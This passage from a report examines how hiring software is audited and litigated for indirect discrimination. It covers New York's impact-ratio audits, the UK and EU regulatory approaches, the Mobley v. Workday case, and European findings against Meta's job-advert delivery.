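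The model table leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 27% (170/640) if none of the 250 were selected and 66% (420/640) if all were. If the rate for White applicants stays at 52%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27, although the table reports 0.84.

In the audits that reported how many applicants were unknown, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues concede is unlikely. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else. That assumption may be too mild, since people who expect discrimination have a reason to leave demographic questions blank.

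They recommend also publishing the selection rate for applicants whose demographic category is unknown, which would narrow the limits with almost no extra work. If the model table reported that 120 of the 250 had passed, the range for Black applicants would shrink to between 0.63 and 1.10.

The city forbids auditors from guessing each person's group from their name. Suppose two groups are the same size, the tool selects 50% of one and 30% of the other, and the guesses are wrong for 30% of each group. The selection rate would be 44% (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 30) for people labelled as the first group and 36% for those labelled as the second. The true ratio of 0.6 would appear as 0.82 and pass the four-fifths rule. If the tool penalised names associated with one group, the guesses could instead exaggerate the disparity, because the people with the most recognisable names would be the easiest to label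 and the most heavily penalised.

Some recruitment tools, however, inferred gender and ethnicity from candidates' names, which the UK Information Commissioner's Office considered unfair processing of personal data, according to the law firm BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024). The regulator, which enforces data protection law, audited developers and providers of these tools, with their consent, between August 2023 and May 2024. It also found a lack of accuracy testing and unnecessary collection of personal data, and made 296 recommendations, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*. Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* notes that the audits did not cover generative AI or tools that process biometric data, so they provide no evidence about LLMs that judge CVs.

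The British audits covered how vendors handled data, while New York's cover only results. A New York auditor could therefore calculate all 23 ratios correctly without finding out that a tool was guessing applicants' ethnicity.

### People who never applied

An impact ratio covers only people who applied. New York's law also exempts software that searches a CV database or invites people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates.

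Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are qualified for a job, but an advertising system shows the vacancy to only 200 of the women and 800 of the men. Everyone who sees it applies, and the screening tool selects half of each group. The audit ratio is 1.00 because it compares selection rates among applicants only. Among all the qualified people, 10% of the women and 40% of the men are selected, a ratio of 0.25.

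The law may deter some people from applying for jobs. It assumes that applicants will read about a tool and avoid employers whose audits look bad. *Null Compliance* cites research in which equal opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers, and notices about hiring software might do the same. The next year's audit would not include the people who were deterred.

### Few audits and few complaints

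For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked 391 employers in late 2023 for the audits and notices that the law requires, searching for up to half an hour per employer. The employers were chosen mainly because they had hired Cornell graduates. Only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their tool did not have enough influence to count. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

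Some employers also had a reason to hide bad results. The maximum fine is $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, which may be less than the cost of a discrimination lawsuit that uses the audit as evidence. Auditors said in interviews that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers also learned of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8. Published results are therefore probably better than typical audit results.

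Only nine of the 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the ACLU, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they studied. These findings are closer than they look because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. If each audit had 23 ratios, and each ratio had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

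In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's system for enforcing the law ineffective. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. All 32 had published audits, so neither count covers employers that published nothing.

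The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by Timko and Schmidt for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits. Many violations would go unreported even if the hotline worked, because applicants who get no notice have little reason to suspect that software was involved.

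The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, citing limited resources.

That may change under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new data analysis division. Levine's early priorities include pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a report on how the city's own use of such tools affects its employees, including in hiring.

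### The case for a simple ratio

Despite these problems, an impact ratio is easy to calculate and does not require access to the model. This matters because New York makes the employer responsible for the audit, while the vendor usually controls the software. Auditors have struggled to get the data they need, and the law gives them no right to inspect the model or experiment with it. They may therefore be unable to change one applicant's details and compare the scores, as Collier did at St George's.

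A ratio can also reveal a disparity before anyone knows its cause. A table with the right categories would have shown the disparities produced by both the hypothetical model that rejected everyone with a career gap and the one that relied on postcode. At St George's, such a table might have prompted questions years earlier.

An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, but it does not measure whether the tool selects the right people. An employer that chose applicants by lottery would pass on average, as would a tool that selected equal shares of men and women but picked the wrong women. A low ratio can also have a lawful explanation, and distinguishing this from proxy discrimination takes further analysis. If employers treat 0.8 as a target, vendors may adjust their tools until the ratio passes without fixing the underlying errors.

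The ratio is still useful despite these objections, though it shouldn't be treated as conclusive. Most of these failures come from how the figures are calculated and published. The city could require results for each employer and type of job at the cut-off actually used, with confidence intervals and the selection rate of people whose group is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public register, which would make missing and altered audits easier to spot.

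Illinois and Connecticut put less weight on published figures than New York City does. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment, and it specifically bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices to applicants but no audit, although courts may consider an employer's own bias testing.

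### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act puts most of the duties on the vendor, starting with the data used to build the tool. It classifies recruitment software, including software that targets job adverts, as high-risk, so it covers people whom New York's audits don't count.

Article 10 of the Act requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, error-free and complete. Vendors must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The first requirement addresses representation bias, and the second would cover a model that learns from decisions it has already influenced. Label bias is harder to catch this way, because a record that a recruiter rejected someone can be accurate even if the rejection was unfair.

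Checking for racial or disability bias requires data on race or disability, which European data protection law normally restricts. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act lets vendors of high-risk systems process this data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also protect the sensitive data, limit access to it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. They cannot share it with other parties, which could make it difficult to use an outside auditor. The permission also doesn't help if applicants never stated their ethnicity.

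The EU AI Act does not require a public table of selection rates, so an applicant in Paris would not have the figures that New York employers are supposed to post. The Act's rules for recruitment software also do not apply yet. An amendment passed in 2026 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the duties on data governance unchanged, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The legal scholar Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment postponed those demands without fixing them.

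## Mobley v. Workday: proving indirect discrimination by software

An applicant who suspects hiring software of discrimination can sue without waiting for an audit, as Derek Mobley did in February 2023. He sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to receive and sort applications. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) calls the case the first to challenge AI screening software broadly. Nearly four years later, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. The rulings so far concern whether applicants can sue a vendor, under which laws, and whether they can sue together.

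### More than 100 rejections

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises the allegations of Mobley, an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday, and was rejected every time. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, and its requirements allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and had a rejection by 1:50 a.m. the same day.

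A rejection at that hour suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show what rejected him. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, like the ones on Nadia's form, also triggers an instant rejection without any AI.

Judge Rita Lin gave weight to the number of rejections because they came from many employers in different industries, with Workday as the common factor, though Mobley's CV was also common to them all. According to plaintiffs' figures reported in Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. At those odds, if a million people each applied 100 times, about 375 of them would get no offer by chance alone.

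The rejections were enough for the case to continue because, on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the claim is plausible.

### Workday's account of its product

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the company's latest court filings. The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new one. Workday says that two different companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

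Workday's Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday told the court it does not "recommend" or "screen out" applicants. Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with those ratings and with Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations".

Workday also told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That would not rule out disparate impact, because other details can act as proxies for these characteristics. The model in the postcode example had no data on race either, and Mobley's CV listed Morehouse, a historically Black college, and gave 1995 as his graduation year. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which could carry past bias into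 the scores. Workday disputes this.

### When a vendor counts as an employer

US employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday was not hiring for any of these jobs. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024, partly because it did not show why the law should cover a software vendor. He filed a new one, and in July 2024 she allowed most of it to proceed.

She rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. The law defines an agency as a firm that finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. But she agreed that Workday could be the employers' agent. The federal laws on race, age and disability all define "employer" to include "any agent" of one, and some appeals courts had held outside firms liable when employers delegated their traditional functions to them. Rejecting applicants is one of those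 functions. The EEOC supported this reading at the time, arguing that a vendor is an agent if the employer has given it "significant authority" to act on its behalf, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*.

Workday objected that the word "agent" only makes employers responsible for what their agents do. Judge Lin replied with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool do not know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally, and nobody is liable unless the vendor is.

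Her ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because the employer chose the rule. Workday could be liable because its software allegedly took part in choosing whom to reject. Workday now argues that recruiters at each employer made the decisions, and that a court could therefore judge its role only job by job. The University of Washington experiment showed that people can follow software closely while formally making the choice themselves, but whether such influence amounts to delegation is a separate legal question.

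Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley's allegation that Workday knew about the effects of its tools did not show that it intended them. Mobley can ask to restore these claims if he finds evidence of intent. For now, the federal case depends on disparate impact.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other people to join his age claim in a collective action, which includes only those who opt in. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet this last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire,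 and either the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically.

Workday warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software. The 1.1 billion figure is a poor guide to the group's size because it includes rejections by employers that had never switched on an AI feature.

The certification was preliminary, and the plaintiffs had to meet only a low standard of proof. In July 2025 Judge Lin extended it to the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

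On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked her to certify nationwide classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. A class action can cover people who have never heard of the case, so the classes could include millions. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) explains that the 15,000 could still sue individually if Workday wins. But few individuals could afford the statistical work these claims require, and a single person's applications would rarely reveal a pattern.

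### The rulings of 2026

On 6 March 2026 Judge Lin confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only existing employees can. The relevant clause refers both to how an employer classifies "his employees" and to depriving "any individual" of opportunities. The AARP Foundation, affiliated with an advocacy group for older Americans, argued that "any individual" includes applicants, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). Workday pointed out that Congress had considered adding applicants to the law but had not done so.

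In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing thought the March order changed little because Judge Lin's court had already taken this position in 2017. The issue could still decide the case, because the Ninth Circuit would hear any appeal and could side with the other two appeals courts. In July Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, so the parties may spend years on an age claim that a higher court later rejects.

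Her next order, dated 22 June 2026, allowed claims under California law even by people who live and applied for jobs outside the state. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she reasoned that the conduct took place in California because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also reasoned that California law makes Workday directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable.

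The June order also revived a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma. Judge Lin had dismissed it in March because Hughes had not explained how the software could have discriminated against her. The new version alleges that the tools use signs of ill health, such as medical leave and interruptions in employment, as proxies. A model that marked down every career gap would disadvantage people who had stopped work for treatment, even if it could not detect cancer or asthma, as Bussing doubted screening software could. It would disadvantage Nadia in the same way for the gap she took to raise her children.

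Judge Lin dismissed a new claim about discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. She did not rule on whether the software treats Asian applicants fairly.

### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

So far, the two sides have argued mostly about allegations. To win, the plaintiffs need evidence for each step of a disparate-impact claim, and they have very little of it themselves.

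| Step | Who must prove it | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific practice | Applicants | Which features were on, their settings, and how recruiters used the results | Workday and its customers |
| A gap caused by the practice | Applicants | Scores and outcomes, with each applicant's age, race, sex or disability | Workday hosts applications, but often nobody has recorded these traits |
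| Job-relatedness | Defendant | Whether scores predict performance in the job | Workday has the scores, its customers the performance records |
| A less discriminatory alternative | Applicants | Results from a modified tool | Mostly Workday, which can change the tool and rerun it |

This sequence applies under Title VII, which covers race and sex. The age claim differs after the second step. The defendant need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and applicants cannot win by pointing to a better alternative. The age claim, which has attracted 15,000 people, is therefore easier to defend against than a similar claim about race.

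In 2024 Judge Lin accepted that using algorithmic tools to screen applicants is a specific practice. Workday argues that there is no single practice, because thousands of employers configure different features in different ways. A skills-matching tool may rank older applicants lower if one employer's posting asks for a programming language released last year, but the same tool will favour them if another employer's posting asks for 20 years of experience.

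Judge Lin ruled in 2025 that whether the system has a disparate impact is a question for the group as a whole, even if the effect varies between employers. She compared the system to a nationwide promotion policy that produces larger gaps in some regions than in others. If an employer alone had chosen the criteria, Workday would be in the same position as the maker of the spreadsheet, and that employer's applicants would not belong to the collective. She left Workday free to show later that its system does not work in a unified way, and Workday is now trying to do so.

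The average penalty across employers cannot show whether the tool applies a single practice to all of them. A tool that takes six points off older applicants at every employer would produce the same average as one that takes off 12 points at half the employers and none at the rest, but only the first looks like a single practice. An expert could tell them apart by running two CVs, identical except for graduation dates of 1995 and 2015, through each employer's settings. This test would miss penalties on skills or job titles that are more common among older people, so the expert would have to vary those too.

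One of Mobley's own allegations makes the problem harder. He claimed that Workday's Assessment Connector feature learned which groups each employer disfavoured and recommended their members less often. Workday says the feature only connects employers to other companies' AI. If Mobley is right, this is label bias, and which groups it harmed, and how much, would depend on each employer's past decisions. The plaintiffs could answer that learning from those decisions is itself the common practice. The Connector is not among the three features that Workday lists as challenged in its latest brief.

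Workday says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. According to Workday, the expert did not analyse age because the data that Workday and others handed over contained no ages. If that is accurate, the most important part of the age claim has no statistical support yet.

In 2025 Judge Lin suggested using graduation year or length of experience to identify applicants over 40. These proxies for age would help to measure discrimination that they might also have caused. Misjudging applicants' ages would usually make the gap between older and younger applicants look smaller, as wrong guesses about ethnicity can in a bias audit.

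Workday also disputes causation by pointing out that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a feature halved an applicant's chance of an interview from 6% to 3%, 94 of every 100 employers without it would still reject or ignore her, compared with 97 of every 100 with it. The declarations also come from people who joined the case because they had been turned down.

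A better comparison would use every applicant to both kinds of employer, before and after some of them switched a feature on. In this invented example, the feature is very probably the cause:

| Employers | Period | Under 40 advanced | 40 or over advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched it on | Before | 30% | 27% | 0.90 |
| Switched it on | After | 30% | 18% | 0.60 |
| Never used it | Earlier | 30% | 27% | 0.90 |
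| Never used it | Later | 30% | 27% | 0.90 |

The ratio falls only where employers began using the feature. One employer might have changed its recruiters or vacancies when it began using the feature, but many employers are unlikely to have all done so. Workday can see which customers have enabled its AI features, and it also hosts the applications. Its contracts bar it from looking at personal data except under a court order.

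If the plaintiffs prove a disparity, the defence needs evidence that the scores measure something the job requires. Matching a CV to the skills in a posting may not be enough, because a posting may list skills the job doesn't need. If employees rated "good" perform as well as those rated "strong", an employer cannot justify the additional disparity from interviewing only applicants rated "strong". Comparing their performance is hard, because employers that trust the ratings will have hired few people with low ones. It is also unclear how a vendor would defend its scores for thousands of different jobs.

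Suppose the tool advances 30% of White applicants and 18% of Black applicants, and 60% of those it advances are suitable. An alternative version that ignores the name of the college advances 30% and 27%, and 59% of those are suitable. The plaintiffs would have a strong argument that the employer should have used the alternative, but they could not discover that version without testing the model or having Workday test it. They must also show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative, which is difficult if nobody had offered it one.

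### Washington's retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has reversed its position on disparate impact during the case. In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley and cited its own guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Office of Legal Counsel went further in its opinion of 9 June 2026, calling the EEOC's approach unconstitutional.

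The order, like the opinion, argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to balance their hiring by race. This is a real danger, particularly when an employer or vendor treats an impact ratio of 0.8 as a target.

Defenders of disparate impact reply that a gap alone does not make an employer liable, because the employer can justify the practice. The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests, which excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and it had not shown that these requirements measured ability to do the jobs. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. Many remedies also treat everyone alike, such as dropping a test or deleting the name of a college from every CV.

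The disparate impact doctrine matters more when software screens applicants, because a model can learn a penalty that nobody intended, as Amazon's did. Without the doctrine, Mobley would need evidence that someone at Workday meant to exclude people like him, and Judge Lin has already dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in this case.

The constitutional objection is weaker for age than for race, because courts give governments much more freedom to classify people by age. But the retreat could still remove some support for the age claim if the EEOC abandoned its longstanding view that the ADEA protects applicants. Judge Lin found that view persuasive in her March order, although her reading of the statute does not depend on it.

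Private lawsuits can continue, but applicants have lost the help of the EEOC, which can demand an employer's records before anyone sues. A private applicant must persuade a judge that the claim is plausible before getting those records, often without knowing whether the employer used AI at all. Without that help, cases like Mobley's, or the similar claim against Sirius XM, are harder to start.

States can provide some protection against indirect discrimination. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of 14 states declared in September 2026 that disparate impact liability remains lawful and enforceable under their own statutes. Law360 reports that New York and New Jersey have recently created their own protections. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from defending themselves by arguing that an AI tool made the decision.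 This part of the state's law took effect a year before its notice requirements. If Judge Lin's June ruling survives, California law could also protect applicants in states without such rules, provided the vendor screens them from California.

Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, does not require the plaintiffs to prove a gap between groups. Filed in California in January 2026, it alleges that the vendor compiled scored profiles of applicants without telling them, in breach of consumer-reporting law. A victory would give applicants the right to see and correct such profiles, and the profiles could supply some of the evidence that discrimination claims lack.

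### Facebook's job adverts in the Netherlands and France

Two European equality bodies have already found indirect discrimination by software at an earlier stage of recruitment, deciding who sees a job advert. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in how it showed job adverts to Facebook users. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in a decision dated October 2025. Both acted on complaints from the campaign group Global Witness and national women's organisations.

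Global Witness tested the algorithm without needing access to it. It bought adverts for real vacancies, set no restriction by sex, and asked Facebook to find people likely to click. Facebook then reported how many men and women had seen each one. In an early test in Britain in 2021, 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. Facebook having more users of one sex cannot explain this, because it would skew both adverts towards that sex. The group also found strong skews in the Netherlands and France.

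Click data can turn a moderate difference in interest into a near-total difference in who sees an advert. Suppose an employer pays €1 per click for a nursery advert, and 3% of women and 2% of men who see it click. Each view is worth three cents to Facebook from a woman and two cents from a man. If other advertisers will pay 2.5 cents for a view, Facebook earns most by showing the nursery advert only to women. Men then make none of the clicks, although they would have made 40% if both sexes had seen the advert equally often. Facebook also collects no further evidence that some men are interested, which is another example of selective feedback.

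Competing bids vary from one user to the next, so the skew is rarely complete. Those bids can also cause a skew if other advertisers pay more to reach women. The delivery figures cannot separate these causes, but a finding of indirect discrimination does not require separating them. Under EU law, once a complainant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. Meta therefore could not win simply because outsiders did not know how its algorithm worked. Mobley, by contrast, must prove that Workday's software caused a gap.

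Meta has said that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by sex. That does not address the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted either sex and the skew arose in delivery. Meta said it disagreed with the French decision and was considering its options.

Neither decision binds Meta as a court judgment would. The Dutch institute said Meta should revise its algorithm, and the French body gave the company three months to report what it would do. Complainants can cite the decisions in court, but neither body can award damages to a woman who never saw an advert for a mechanic's job. Mobley's case could lead to damages and an order to change the software.

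Meta would find it hard to argue that no alternative exists. In 2022 it settled a case with the US Justice Department over housing adverts and agreed to build a system to reduce differences between the people who see an advert and the wider eligible audience. The system compares the two groups and adjusts delivery accordingly. Meta later said it would extend the system to job adverts in the United States.
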